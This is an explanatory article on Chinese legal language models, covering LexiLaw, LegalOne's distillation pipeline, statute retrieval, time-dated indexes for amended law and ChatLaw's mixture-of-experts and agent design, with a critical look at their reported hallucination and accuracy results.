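LexiLaw's lead developer was Haitao Li of Tsinghua University, who later led the LexEval and LegalOne projects. LexiLaw was made by tuning ChatGLM-6B on legal material mixed with BELLE 1.5M, a large general Chinese instruction set. According to SourcePulse's summary of LexiLaw's code page, this variety prevents overfitting, in which a model fits its training samples so closely that it does worse on new questions.

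The project offers three versions of the model, each tuned by a different method:

- LoRA trains only small added matrices.
- P-tuning v2 also leaves the weights fixed. It trains a short series of extra vectors that the model processes in every layer along with the user's text, and these steer its output.
- Full fine-tuning changes all six billion weights. It gives the model the most room to absorb new material and also the most room to overwrite what it had learned before.

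The listed training hardware is seven graphics cards with 40 gigabytes of memory each, which a university group could obtain. Comparing the three versions on the same legal questions would help anyone choosing a method, but the summary includes no scores for any of them.

The evidence for LexiLaw's accuracy is thin. SourcePulse reports that the model had better legal accuracy than the original ChatGLM and cited relevant laws better, but gives no figures. The project also forbids commercial use and warns that it cannot guarantee correct output in real legal situations.

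LexEval, a benchmark from LexiLaw's own lead developer, gives a less favourable picture. Li and colleagues tested 38 models, including LexiLaw, which scored below its base model, ChatGLM, on ten of the 14 tasks, above it on two and level on two. LexiLaw's developers had no obvious reason to make it look worse, so the result deserves some weight. However, most LexEval tasks are multiple-choice, and tuning on conversations may have made LexiLaw worse at picking a letter without making its legal advice worse. Even so, these scores don't support the claim that legal tuning improved on the base model.

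### How a teacher's errors reach the student

LexiLaw could also have inherited errors from other projects, because it borrowed datasets from LawGPT_zh and Lawyer LLaMA, and ChatGPT had written much of that data. If ChatGPT cited the wrong article for a rule in one of those datasets, LexiLaw could have learned the mistake even though its developers never put the question to ChatGPT.

Researchers call this method distillation. A stronger model, the teacher, writes the answers, and a smaller model, the student, learns to reproduce them. Scattered mistakes do limited harm, because the student sees the right answer more often than any one wrong answer. Consistent mistakes do more harm because, for example, if the teacher always attributes a rule to a repealed statute, the student trains on that error repeatedly and sees no correct examples to contradict it.

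In describing LegalOne, Li and colleagues argue that even the most advanced general models have weaknesses in factual accuracy and in choosing the applicable law, and that copying their output may spread and amplify the errors. Court judgments are more trustworthy, but judges write them for other professionals and often leave out intermediate steps, such as how they identified the point in dispute. The group addresses these problems with a pipeline called LEAD (Legal Agentic CoT Distillation), where CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer.

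The pipeline starts from judgments of the past five years. A program splits each one into facts, reasoning and decision, extracts the statutes the court cited and links them to a legal database. A large Qwen3 model then grades each case from 1 to 5 for how complete and complex its facts are. The group drops cases below 3, and takes fewer cases of common types and more of rare ones.

Some questions ask the model to derive one part of a judgment from another, such as the decision from the facts. A language model writes others in the role of a litigant, lawyer or judge. The rest come from users of online legal advice sites and are often vague.

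A general model writes the answers by following a procedure that the group designed with senior practitioners. To predict a judgment, it establishes the facts, identifies the issues, retrieves the rules, applies them and reaches a conclusion. At each step, the prompt contains instructions from legal professionals, including common pitfalls, and the model can search a database of statutes and precedents. The model also follows a template from legal theory, such as the syllogism, which applies a rule to the facts to reach a result.

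A strong model then merges the partial reasoning into one continuous argument. Finally, another model scores each sample from 1 to 10 on reasoning, consistency, concision and language, and gives an overall mark. The group discards any sample with a score below 7. The final set, which also includes general data, has 500,000 samples. LegalOne was trained on this set twice, at a maximum learning rate of 0.00002, one fifteenth of the maximum used in continued pretraining.

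Retrieval gives the teacher model real sources to cite, which should make LEAD's answers more accurate than those a model generates from memory. The final checks are less convincing because, although the scoring model considers legal soundness as part of reasoning quality, Li and colleagues describe no step that compares the articles in a finished answer with the database. They had already extracted the statutes the court cited in each case, so a program could have done part of that comparison automatically.

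### Removing the references

In LEAD, the teacher has the statutes in its prompt, but the student will have to answer users who supply none. If the training answers mention the supplied documents, the student may learn to refer to documents that are not there. Li and colleagues therefore use a strong model to rewrite each answer with minimal changes, keeping the conclusion and the structure of the reasoning but removing direct citations and phrases such as "according to the reference materials", so that the answer reads as the model's own analysis. They call this knowledge internalisation and state that it reduces hallucination.

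The rewriting prevents false references to missing documents, but its effect on citations of law is less clear and depends on what the student model has already learned. If the student learned the provision during continued pretraining, the rewritten answer is good practice in recalling it. If not, the answer trains the student to state a rule confidently without a source. The teacher model could copy the article from its prompt, but the student is trained on the answer without that article.

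The result could also depend on how much the rewriting removes. An answer without article numbers gives the student model no wrong numbers to copy, but it is also harder to check. LegalOne does cite articles in its answers. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the 8-billion-weight version predicts the judgment in an online gambling case, citing Article 303, Paragraph 2 of the Criminal Law twice and giving the penalty as up to five years in prison, or five to ten years in serious cases.

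Those are the current ranges, which took effect in March 2021. For conduct that ended before then, Chinese courts apply the older, lighter text, which sets a limit of three years in ordinary cases. The defendant in the example began in June 2017, so if the gambling stopped before March 2021, the model cited a real article but gave the wrong version of it. Unlike a citation generated from the model's weights, one copied from a supplied document can carry a date that a reader could check.

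Li and colleagues did not test the rewriting step on its own, and did not count fabricated or miscited articles before and after it. Their claim that it reduces hallucination is reasonable but unmeasured, and research on tuning models with unfamiliar facts gives some reason to expect that it could increase hallucination instead.

### Tuning as a way to add facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues sorted factual questions by whether a model could already answer them, then varied the share of unfamiliar facts in the tuning data. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it made more errors on facts it had previously got right, and the increase was proportional to the share of unfamiliar facts it had learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm but left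 most of the new facts unlearned.

A common explanation is that tuning teaches a general habit as well as particular answers. If many sample answers contain facts the model has no basis for, it learns to make specific statements without a basis, and it does the same with other questions.

A later study, *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal and colleagues, 2026), examined whether a tuned model can use the new facts at all. The researchers tuned the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library, using a form of LoRA that trained about 1% of the weights. They chose a new library because its function names were unlikely to be in the original training data.

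The model did well on test questions that closely resembled the training questions. GPT-4 graded about 44% of its answers as correct, another 38% as correct with extra details, and 18% as wrong. Its answers averaged 86 words, against 48 in the reference answers. On 38 harder questions that each combined two earlier ones, 24% of its answers were wrong. In one of them, the model confidently said that the library could process audio and video, although according to the reference answer, video would probably need additional tools.

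The researchers then examined 39 individual function names and separated those whose purpose is plain from the name, such as add_data, from less obvious ones such as test_cache. Only the names that passed one test went on to the next:

| Test | Names that reveal their purpose | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what the function does | 20 of 23 | 3 of 16 |
| Give the function for a described task | 9 of 20 | 0 of 3 |
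| Pick the right name from a list of similar ones | 1 of 9 | None left to test |
| Recognise the likeness to a function on another platform | 0 of 1 | None left to test |

The 0% score on uncommon names, down from about 80% on familiar-looking questions, is based on only three names. The drop from 87% to 19% in the first test is better supported, and it suggests that the model often worked out its descriptions from the names and had learned little about the functions themselves. The third test supports this interpretation, since the model usually failed once the wrong options also had plausible names.

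The study did not cover law, and it used a small dataset and a model from 2023, so its percentages do not carry over to legal models. Porwal and colleagues suggest that a larger model might do better. But article numbers are like the uncommon names. A model can often guess the content of a rule from the situation in the question, which makes its answer look informed, though it has nothing similar to help it guess the number.

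### What LegalOne's stages suggest

LegalOne's results fit this account in part. Li and colleagues tuned the Qwen3 base models on the LEAD data, with and without continued pretraining first. They compared both with Qwen3's own assistant, which its developer had post-trained from the same base. The table gives scores in per cent on JEC-QA, the set of questions from the legal qualification examination, and on LexEval:

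| Model | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEC-QA: Qwen3's own assistant | 28.13 | 39.63 | 44.61 |
| JEC-QA: LEAD tuning alone | 26.26 | 46.02 | 52.56 |
| JEC-QA: continued pretraining, then LEAD tuning | 39.78 | 53.83 | 56.37 |
| LexEval: Qwen3's own assistant | 49.54 | 56.71 | 60.06 |
| LexEval: LEAD tuning alone | 44.77 | 59.69 | 63.68 |
| LexEval: continued pretraining, then LEAD tuning | 57.07 | 66.11 | 68.32 |

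The two larger models scored higher on both tests after tuning on legal answers than after Qwen3's general post-training. The smallest model got worse, and Li and colleagues guess that it lacked the legal background to follow complex legal instructions. When it went through continued pretraining before tuning, it scored more than 13 points higher on JEC-QA than with tuning alone. This roughly fits the idea that instruction tuning works best on facts already in the model's training data.

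Some of that gain may come from training on the sample answers more often, because the group also included all of its tuning data in the final phase of continued pretraining for the models in those rows. The study didn't test a version tuned on ordinary distilled answers, so the gains at the larger sizes could come from the legal subject matter as much as from LEAD's procedure.

Neither test counts invented citations in free-text answers. Researchers could measure the effect of removing the references by tuning two copies of one model on the same questions, one with the rewritten answers and the other with the relevant articles in its prompt and answers that cite them. They could then count the wrong article numbers from each copy, with and without articles supplied. The second copy would probably do worse without the articles. A developer who can supply the articles for every question has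 less need to remove the references.

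## Giving the model the statutes when it answers

To set up retrieval, a developer splits the statutes into single articles and stores them in an index. When a user asks a question, a search program compares it with every article in the index and adds the few best matches to the prompt.

### Matching a lay question to an article

People seldom describe their problems in the language of statutes. They ask what to do about a pet that bites, while the relevant chapter of the Civil Code concerns damage that domestic animals cause to others. *STARD* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain why searching statutes is hard. The dataset has 1,543 questions from the Chinese government's legal advice website, and law students picked the articles that answer each question from an index of 55,348 articles. About 45% of the questions needed more than one article. For example, a question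 about disclosing a patient's medical information needed one article of the Personal Information Protection Law and two of the Civil Code.

The students often disagreed about which articles were relevant (their kappa was 0.53, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Su and colleagues kept only the questions on which two students chose the same articles, so the test probably leaves out some of the hardest questions.

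Search programs compare texts mainly by shared words or by meaning. The standard formula for shared words, called BM25, is

score = Σ idf(w) · f(w)·(k + 1) / [ f(w) + k·(1 − b + b·L/L_avg) ]

The sum runs over the words in the question. f(w) is the number of times the word w appears in the article, and idf(w) is a weight that is larger for words that are rare in the index. L is the article's length, L_avg is the average article length, and the constant b controls how much the score is reduced for long articles. The constant k limits the effect of repetition. With k = 1.5, a common setting, a word that appears once in an article of average length adds 1.0 times its weight to the score, a word that appears three times adds 1.67 times its weight, and no word can add more than 2.5 times its weight.

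Dense retrieval searches by meaning, using a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers. The network learns to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so a search for "pet" can find a text that says "domestic animal".

Su and colleagues tested methods of both kinds. The best one found 90.7% of the relevant articles when it returned 100 articles per question. A system that gives the model only three or six articles will miss more.

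Newer systems rewrite the question before searching. In *LegalMALR* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen3 model restates the question from several legal angles, and the program searches with each version. A larger model then ranks all the retrieved articles by whether the facts of the question meet their conditions. The system clearly outperformed standard retrieval on both the STARD questions and 118 harder ones, 28 of which users of an existing search product had reported as failures.

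### Lawyer LLaMA's retriever and its hallucination test

For Lawyer LLaMA, Huang and colleagues built their own retriever on RoBERTa, a small language model that analyses text but does not write it. They trained it on questions from people seeking legal advice, each paired with up to three statute articles that legal professionals had marked as needed for the answer. Programs that predict articles from the facts in court judgments already existed, but clients describe facts less formally and less completely than judges do.

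On questions held back from training, the retriever's first choice covered 54.3% of the necessary articles, and its first three choices covered 80.7%. The prompt included those three, so about one necessary article in five was missing. When a question needed only one article, at least two of the three were irrelevant.

The group also used the retriever to prepare training data. When ChatGPT wrote sample answers to questions about marriage, it tended to cite outdated or non-existent articles, so the group added the retriever's top three articles to ChatGPT's prompt for about 16,000 answers. ChatLaw also adds search results to its prompt.

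The group tested whether retrieval reduced hallucination by asking the model the 37 marriage questions from its comparison of training answers, first on their own and then with three retrieved articles each. The same three annotators, who had legal backgrounds, checked the answers for fabricated and miscited articles. The group used the version tuned on the 850 expert explanations because later versions had trained on consultation answers that might already contain the articles needed.

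These are the rates among answers that mentioned articles, with approximate 95% intervals in brackets:

| Error in the answer | Question alone | With three retrieved articles |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated article | 64.8% (48–78%) | 25.9% (14–42%) |
| Miscited article | 60.2% (44–74%) | 14.8% (7–30%) |

The intervals are based on an assumed 36 answers in each column. All four rates correspond to whole-number counts out of 108, which would fit 36 answers each marked by three annotators. Marks on the same answer are not independent, so using 108 as the sample size would make the intervals too narrow.

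The rows in the paper's table compare answers with and without retrieval, as its text explains. The table mislabels them with the names of two sets of training explanations from another experiment, which makes the result look like a comparison of training data.

The improvement is clear despite the small sample, since the intervals do not overlap for either kind of error. However, all the questions concerned marriage, and the Civil Code's book on marriage and family has only 79 articles. Searching tax or company law would probably be harder.

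The rates also leave out answers that cite nothing. When the group asked whether cousins can marry, the model without retrieval cited Article 21 of the Marriage Law and listed three real grounds on which a marriage is void, plus three invented ones. With the articles in its prompt, the model correctly answered that cousins cannot marry under the Civil Code. But it gave no article number, so a reader would have to find the article to check the answer.

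### Why supplied articles do not end fabrication

Even with retrieval, about a quarter of the answers that mentioned articles contained a fabricated one. Some of these errors probably occur because the search misses the right article, leaving the model to produce the rule from its weights. The version tested also had little practice using supplied articles, because its examination questions came without them.

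A model can also miscopy an article that the search has correctly found. In *LeKUBE*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2024) put the correct article in the prompts of four Chinese models, including a 13-billion-weight version of ChatLaw, and asked them to recite it. The models reproduced the text exactly in only 32% to 51% of cases. When given a text and asked to name its law and article number, they were correct in 74% to 99% of cases. This fits the Lawyer LLaMA test, in which retrieval cut miscited articles by about three quarters and fabricated ones by 60%. Restating a whole rule gives a model many more chances to make a mistake than copying an article number, which takes only a few tokens.

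The opposite fault is to use every article supplied. Huang and colleagues describe a client who asks about a duty to support a stepdaughter. The search returned Articles 1072 and 26 of the Civil Code, which together answer the question because a step-parent has the same duties as a parent, and parents must raise their children. It also returned an irrelevant provision, Article 1103, which lets a step-parent adopt a stepchild if the biological parents consent. An answer that used all three articles wrongly made support depend on that consent.

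As a remedy, the group added irrelevant articles to the training prompts but based the sample answers only on the relevant ones. When the finished model answers users, its prompt also includes a warning that some of the articles may be irrelevant. To test the training, the group tuned another version on prompts that contained only necessary articles. The annotators judged 26.1% of that version's answers redundant. This was nearly double the rate for the version trained with irrelevant articles, so that rate was a little over 13%. The improvement takes little extra work, but it cannot help when the necessary article is missing.

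### Drafting an answer before searching

In *Reformulating Domain Adaptation of Large Language Models as Adapt-Retrieve-Revise*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to improve the search by using a draft answer as the search text. They trained Baichuan 7B, an open Chinese model, on 50 billion tokens of statutes and judgments, which took about a week on 32 graphics cards. They then tuned it on 52,000 general and 18,000 legal instruction samples.

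Their system answers a question in three steps:

1. The small legal model writes a draft answer that names the law it relies on.
2. A search program looks for the articles closest in meaning to the draft.
3. GPT-4 receives the question, the draft and the articles, and writes the final answer.

A draft answer tends to match a statute better than the question does, because it contains legal terms and restates the rule. Even if the draft cites the wrong article, it can still lead to the right one, because the search compares the meaning of the whole text. On LegalQA, a set of questions that each call for a particular article, the right article was among the top five results 84.5% of the time when the program searched with the draft, and 61.3% when it searched with the question.

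Searching with a draft answer helps only if the draft is good enough. On three of the four tasks, searching with GPT-4's own drafts worked worse than searching with the question. GPT-4 knew too little Chinese law in 2023 to write useful drafts. A stronger general model could probably write its own now, which would remove much of the need for the small legal model.

The comparisons also help to show whether legal training and retrieval add to each other. On the first three tasks, the scores show whether the answer named the right article or charge. On JEC-QA, they show the share of correct answers, and the system searched legal textbooks instead of statutes:

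| System | Find the article for a case | Predict the charge | LegalQA | JEC-QA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 61.7 | 70.7 | 12.0 | 36.2 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4, searching with the question | 72.0 | 74.0 | 33.1 | 41.6 | 55.2 |
| Legal 7B model alone | 83.0 | 82.9 | 41.9 | 39.8 | 61.9 |
| Legal 7B model, searching with the question | 77.3 | 81.3 | 47.4 | 40.8 | 61.7 |
| Legal 7B model drafts and revises | 84.1 | 82.7 | 47.3 | 40.2 | 63.6 |
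| Legal 7B model drafts, GPT-4 revises | 90.6 | 86.9 | 71.1 | 66.2 | 78.7 |

Retrieval raised GPT-4's average score by 10 points but did not raise the small legal model's. The small model improved on LegalQA but got worse at finding the statute article for a case, which suggests that it could not tell good search results from bad ones. Wan and colleagues concluded that it had almost no ability to assess evidence. Scores rose most when the legal model wrote a draft and GPT-4 read the search results. Each task had 250 test questions, so the sampling error is about six points either way, far less than the gain on JEC-QA.

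The effects of legal training and retrieval are still hard to separate. The table has no row for Baichuan before its legal training, so it does not show how much that training added. The first two tasks also use cases from the website that supplied the training judgments, so the legal model may have been trained on some of them. LegalQA and JEC-QA are therefore better evidence, and the combined system had its largest gains there. Legal training and retrieval can probably add to each other, provided that a strong model reads the search results.

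### When the law changes

A developer can update an index on the day a new law takes effect by replacing the old articles with the new ones. A model's weights keep the old rule until the developer retrains the model, and the training data will usually contain many more documents about the old rule than the new one.

China's Civil Code replaced the Marriage Law on 1 January 2021. One of the 37 questions in the Lawyer LLaMA test is whether a person coerced into marriage in 2022 has two years from the end of the coercion to seek an annulment. Both laws set a one-year deadline, but Article 11 of the Marriage Law normally counted it from the registration of the marriage, while Article 1052 of the Civil Code counts it from the end of the coercion.

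Suppose the couple registered the marriage in March 2022, the coercion ended in June 2023, and the victim went to court in December 2023. The deadline under the old rule passed in March 2023, but the current rule gives the victim until June 2024. A model that answers from old judgments could tell the victim to give up a valid claim. If the index is up to date, the search can put Article 1052 in the prompt.

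Wang and colleagues compared the two ways of updating. Law students invented amendments to 180 articles of the Criminal Law and the Civil Code, so the models could not have learned them already. The table gives the results for Baichuan2-13B, a general model that the group had first trained on Chinese statutes, in per cent:

| Method | Recite the new article exactly | Name the article from its text | Apply it to a scenario |
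|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 1.1 | 50.6 | 42.2 |
| Fine-tuning all weights on the new text | 76.7 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
| Updated index, search by shared words | 7.2 | 87.2 | 45.0 |
| Correct article placed in the prompt | 32.2 | 98.9 | 64.4 |

Fine-tuning taught the model to recite the new article but hardly improved its ability to apply it. LoRA had almost no effect on any of the four models. Fine-tuning all the weights damaged ChatLaw, which then got none of the scenario questions right.

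Updating the index did not solve the problem either. The scenario score rose by less than three points when the model relied on search, compared with 22 points when the researchers supplied the right article. Their index held both versions of each amended article, labelled as previous or latest, so the search could return the old one. But updating an index does not change the model's weights, whereas fine-tuning and some direct weight-editing methods damaged its knowledge of laws that had not changed.

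Results with newer models and better search are stronger. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, prepared 115 questions about German provisions amended after the models' training data ended. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email, which has been valid only since January 2025. Before then, the objection had to be in writing. The researchers' search program reads the date in the question and considers only the versions of the law in force then.

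Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the right outcome on 24% of the questions from memory and 87% with this search. GPT-5.1 went from 40% to 83%. Ordinary web search helped less, raising Claude to 63% and GPT-5.1 to 47%. Many questions had only two outcomes, so a model could get some right by chance. Neither model gave fully correct reasoning on any question from memory, but each did on about half with this search.

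The index can also contain errors. Legislatures often publish amendments as instructions, such as replacing one phrase with another, and someone has to merge them into the existing text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which language models produced the exact merged text for only 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. Official consolidated texts are safer to index where they exist.

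### Old cases and old law

The index needs repealed articles as well as current ones, because courts still apply old law to many earlier events. A dispute that reaches court in 2023, for example, may concern a guarantee given in 2016. The index also needs the dates when each version was in force. Searching by meaning cannot replace those dates, because a repealed article and its successor often use nearly the same words. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that a search program cannot infer from similarity that a rule is obsolete.

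An index that holds only current law will fail on questions about the past. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) tested such an index on 209 questions about French tax law at earlier dates. It never returned the version in force at the date asked about, and the answers were no better than without retrieval. The researchers expected this result because they had chosen questions for which the current text would be wrong. The problem is still large, since the article on tax-exempt income alone has had 94 versions.

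Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, built a dated index of 16 major Chinese statutes in all their historical versions. Their program works out the date from the question and removes every article not in force then. It searches the rest by exact keywords, by meaning and by BM25, and combines the three rankings:

score(d) = 3/(60 + r_k) + 2/(60 + r_d) + 1/(60 + r_s)

Here r_k, r_d and r_s are the article's ranks in the keyword, meaning and BM25 searches. An article that ranks fifth in all three scores 6/65, or 0.092. One that ranks first in the meaning search but fortieth in the other two scores 2/61 + 4/100, or 0.073, so consistent matches outrank a single strong one.

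In one example, an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004 depends on whether a recorded will can override a notarised one. The old Inheritance Law did not allow it, but the Civil Code ended the priority of notarised wills. The dated search returned the old law and the model answered correctly, while systems without the date filter applied the Civil Code. Fan and colleagues also asked models to recite articles as they stood in particular years. Their 7-billion-weight model, using the index, scored 96.7 out of 100 for overlap with the official text. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger general model working from memory, scored 63.3.

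A model's weights are a poor place to store the dates of different versions of a statute, since a simple lookup in a dated index can show which version was in force. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models the name of a Chinese statute and a date and asked which version was in force. The best general model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 61% of the time. LegalOne, with 8 billion weights, was right 47% of the time, against 40% for Qwen3.5, a general model of similar size.

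The system must still identify which date determines the applicable law. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) drew test cases from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments, half decided under the Civil Code and half under the laws it replaced. Without retrieval, nine models named the applicable provisions from the facts and the plaintiff's claims. The score was the number of provisions a model named in the right version, divided by the total number of provisions named by the model, the court or both. Every model, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored above 0.70 on cases under the Civil Code and below 0.25 on cases under the old laws.

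The models had mostly learned the law they failed to apply. When asked which of two statutes a provision came from, they were right 88% to 100% of the time. A short reminder to consider when the events took place raised LegalOne's score on old-law cases from 0.09 to 0.28 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from about 0.14 to 0.50. A developer can easily add the same reminder to a retrieval system's prompt.

Selecting statutes by the date of the events can still return the wrong law. The Supreme People's Court's rules on the transition to the Civil Code make an exception for coerced marriages. If a person was coerced into marriage in 2019, the deadline for annulment follows Article 1052 of the Civil Code, although the Marriage Law was in force at the time. A search that filtered only by the date of the marriage would return Article 11 of the Marriage Law and the wrong deadline, so the index also needs the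 transition rules.

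## ChatLaw: a mixture of experts and a team of agents

The Peking University group has built two versions of ChatLaw and presents both as remedies for hallucination. The 2023 version adds a search for legal texts to a fine-tuned model with 13 or 33 billion weights. The 2024 version changes the model's structure and runs it as a team of agents, language models that each carry out one step of a legal consultation.

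### The 2023 version and its search

TechNode's *Peking University releases first open source Chinese legal model ChatLaw* (2023) lists the training material as legal news, forum posts, statutes, judicial interpretations, consultations, examination questions and judgments. According to the project page by Cui and colleagues, the model with 13 billion weights handles general Chinese well but is too small for complex legal questions. The larger model reasons better but sometimes answers in English, because its base model, Anima, was trained on little Chinese text.

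The search works partly by keywords. Suppose a user writes that a friend borrowed money two years ago, has moved house and no longer answers messages. A search on the whole message could drift towards provisions on residence or communications. ChatLaw therefore uses a language model to pick out keywords, such as "loan" and "repayment", and then turns each keyword and the full question into a vector (a list of numbers, as in dense retrieval). The score of provision j is

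score(j) = Σᵢ cos( kᵢ/‖kᵢ‖ + α·q/‖q‖, lⱼ )

Here kᵢ, q and lⱼ are the vectors of keyword i, the question and provision j. Dividing a vector by its length, ‖k‖ or ‖q‖, stops long vectors from dominating, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The constant α sets the influence of the full question. At zero the search uses only the keywords, and as α grows it approaches an ordinary search by meaning.

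Unlike BM25, ChatLaw compares even the keywords by meaning, so it could confuse terms that lawyers keep apart.

A separate model, ChatLaw-Text2Vec, matches users' questions to statutes. According to the English project page, it was trained on 93,000 judgments, but the 2023 paper gives 937,000 cases. The smaller figure is probably a mistranslation of 万, like the one in LawGPT's report.

The 2023 paper also proposes a method for resisting errors in the retrieved texts. The group calls it self-attention, which is confusing because nearly all language models have a standard component with that name. The description is brief, but the method appears to add a "self-suggestion" step, in which the model gives its own view of the question alongside the retrieved references. This could help when the search returns the wrong article and the model knows the right one, but it adds a second source of error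 when the model is wrong too. The group did not compare answers with and without this step.

Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) reported that the smaller ChatLaw averaged 32.76 out of 100 on their LawBench test, against 52.35 for GPT-4. The larger ChatLaw scored lower than the smaller one, although larger models usually did better. In the 2023 ChatLaw paper, the developers report that their model outperformed GPT-4 on examination questions, which they attribute to the many multiple-choice questions in its training data.

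### Four experts in each layer

Cui and colleagues built the 2024 version from InternLM2, an open general model with 7 billion weights. Each layer of such a model consists mainly of an attention part, which lets each token draw on the other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. To turn the model into a mixture of experts, they replaced each feed-forward part with four copies of itself, called experts, and added a small router that sends each token to two of them.

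The project page labels the model 4x7B, but it has far fewer than 28 billion weights because the experts share everything outside the feed-forward layers. The best-known model of this type, Mixtral 8x7B, has 47 billion weights instead of the 56 billion its name suggests, and uses 13 billion of them for each token.

The router multiplies the token's vector x by a trained matrix W, which gives one score per expert. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

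G(x)ᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where s = W·x

The layer's output is G(x)ₐ·Eₐ(x) + G(x)ᵦ·Eᵦ(x), where a and b are the two experts with the largest weights G(x), and E(x) is an expert's output.

Suppose the four scores for a token are 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.61, which add up to about 12.36, so the weights are 0.60, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.05. The token goes to the first two experts. If an entry is 10 in the first expert's output and 5 in the second's, the same entry in the layer's output is 0.60 × 10 + 0.22 × 5, or about 7.1.

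The two weights add up to only 0.82 because the formula drops the other experts' shares without rescaling. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) calculates the weights from the two chosen scores alone, which gives 0.73 and 0.27 and an output of about 8.7.

The difference matters most at the start of training, when all four copies are identical. Mixtral's formula would then reproduce InternLM2's original output, whereas ChatLaw's would shrink it by 18% in this example, and by half if the new router scored all four experts equally. Training would first have to correct this shrinkage. However, the printed formula may be a simplification, and the actual program may rescale the weights.

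The training data contain about 4 million samples in 44 categories, including statute prediction, document drafting and legal consultation. Some samples include the relevant provisions in the question, and others require the model to quote them itself, so that it can work with or without retrieval. Training took about 23 hours on eight graphics cards.

### Whether the experts divide by field of law

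Cui and colleagues describe the experts as a virtual legal team whose members specialise in different fields of law. Nothing in their training loss would produce this division, because the loss depends on how well the model predicts the next token, regardless of which experts it uses. The four experts also begin as copies with the same knowledge.

Jiang and colleagues looked for specialisation by subject among Mixtral's experts and found no obvious pattern. Each expert received a very similar share of the tokens from biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The form of the text had more influence. For example, the router always sent the indentation in program code to the same experts.

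Later research mostly supports the same conclusion. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeats the Mixtral analysis on a newer model and attributes the result to each expert covering many small, unrelated subjects. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examines OLMoE, another open model, and concludes that experts in its deeper layers perform narrow operations, such as closing a LaTeX bracket. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites early multilingual studies in which experts did favour particular languages. But Chinese family law and Chinese contract law share a language and much of their vocabulary, so a router has fewer differences by which to separate them.

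*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) partly supports the idea. It finds that specialisation by subject occurs in individual neurons, which are spread over several experts. The concentration of these neurons in an expert correlates moderately with how strongly the router favours that expert. ChatLaw's experts could therefore lean towards certain fields without dividing the law between them.

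Developers who want a clear division of tasks among experts can train for it. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), ordinary next-token training spread each task over many experts, while adding a loss that tied tasks to experts sent each task mainly to one, with about the same accuracy. *Self-MoE* (2024) uses experts already specialised in areas such as coding and general knowledge, and its router sends most questions to the right one.

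Cui and colleagues could have checked their claim by counting how often the router chose each expert for family, criminal and company law, but they report no such count. The extra experts may still help by giving the model more weights in which to store legal facts, but that benefit would come from size and would not require the experts to specialise.

### A divorce consultation, step by step

The agents follow a fixed procedure modelled on how a law firm works, and each agent's output becomes part of the next one's prompt. Cui and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a user who wants a divorce.

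1. The Legal Assistant collects the facts. It classifies the question as a marital issue and loads a knowledge graph for that type of case, which is a network of linked items that legal experts consider necessary. Here the items include the children, what each spouse wants, their finances and the history of the marriage. The agent fills in what the user has already provided and asks about the rest until it has the necessary information.
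2. The Legal Researcher combines items from the graph into pairs of keywords and searches the internet and legal databases. A language model rates each document for relevance. A second model, called a critic, then reviews what the system has written from the documents and picks the best version, and the process can repeat.
3. The Senior Lawyer drafts advice from the facts and the retrieved law. Its instructions call for as many answers as possible, to cover a wide range of situations, and a further check looks for risks to the user.
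4. The Legal Editor reviews the advice and fits it into a document template. The report in the example covers custody, property, domestic violence, infidelity and the divorce agreement, with references to laws and similar cases.

The first step addresses missing facts, which search alone cannot supply. Under Article 1084 of the Civil Code, a child under two normally stays with the mother, and the court must respect the wishes of a child of eight or older. A user who asks who will get custody without mentioning the child's age has not given the system enough information to apply the article. A model that answers immediately must guess the age or list every possibility.

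The chain can also pass errors along. If the Researcher returns a repealed provision, the Lawyer will probably base its advice on it, and the Editor will include that advice in the report. Internet search makes this more likely, since many web pages still explain the old Marriage Law. The system regenerates any output that breaks the required format, but Cui and colleagues describe no filter by date and no check of the finished report's article numbers against the official text.

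### The scores against GPT-4

Cui and colleagues tested the model without the agents on LawBench and on five years of China's legal qualification examination. These are the LawBench results:

| Part of LawBench | ChatLaw, 2024 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising law | 43.86 | 35.29 |
| Understanding legal texts | 62.11 | 54.41 |
| Applying law | 61.60 | 54.05 |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 60.08 | 52.35 |

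LawBench has two memorising tasks, ten understanding tasks and eight applying tasks, and weighting the three rows by those counts gives the reported averages of 60.08 and 52.35. The gap is 7.73 points on an average of several measures, only some of which count right answers, though the group describes it as 7.73% in accuracy.

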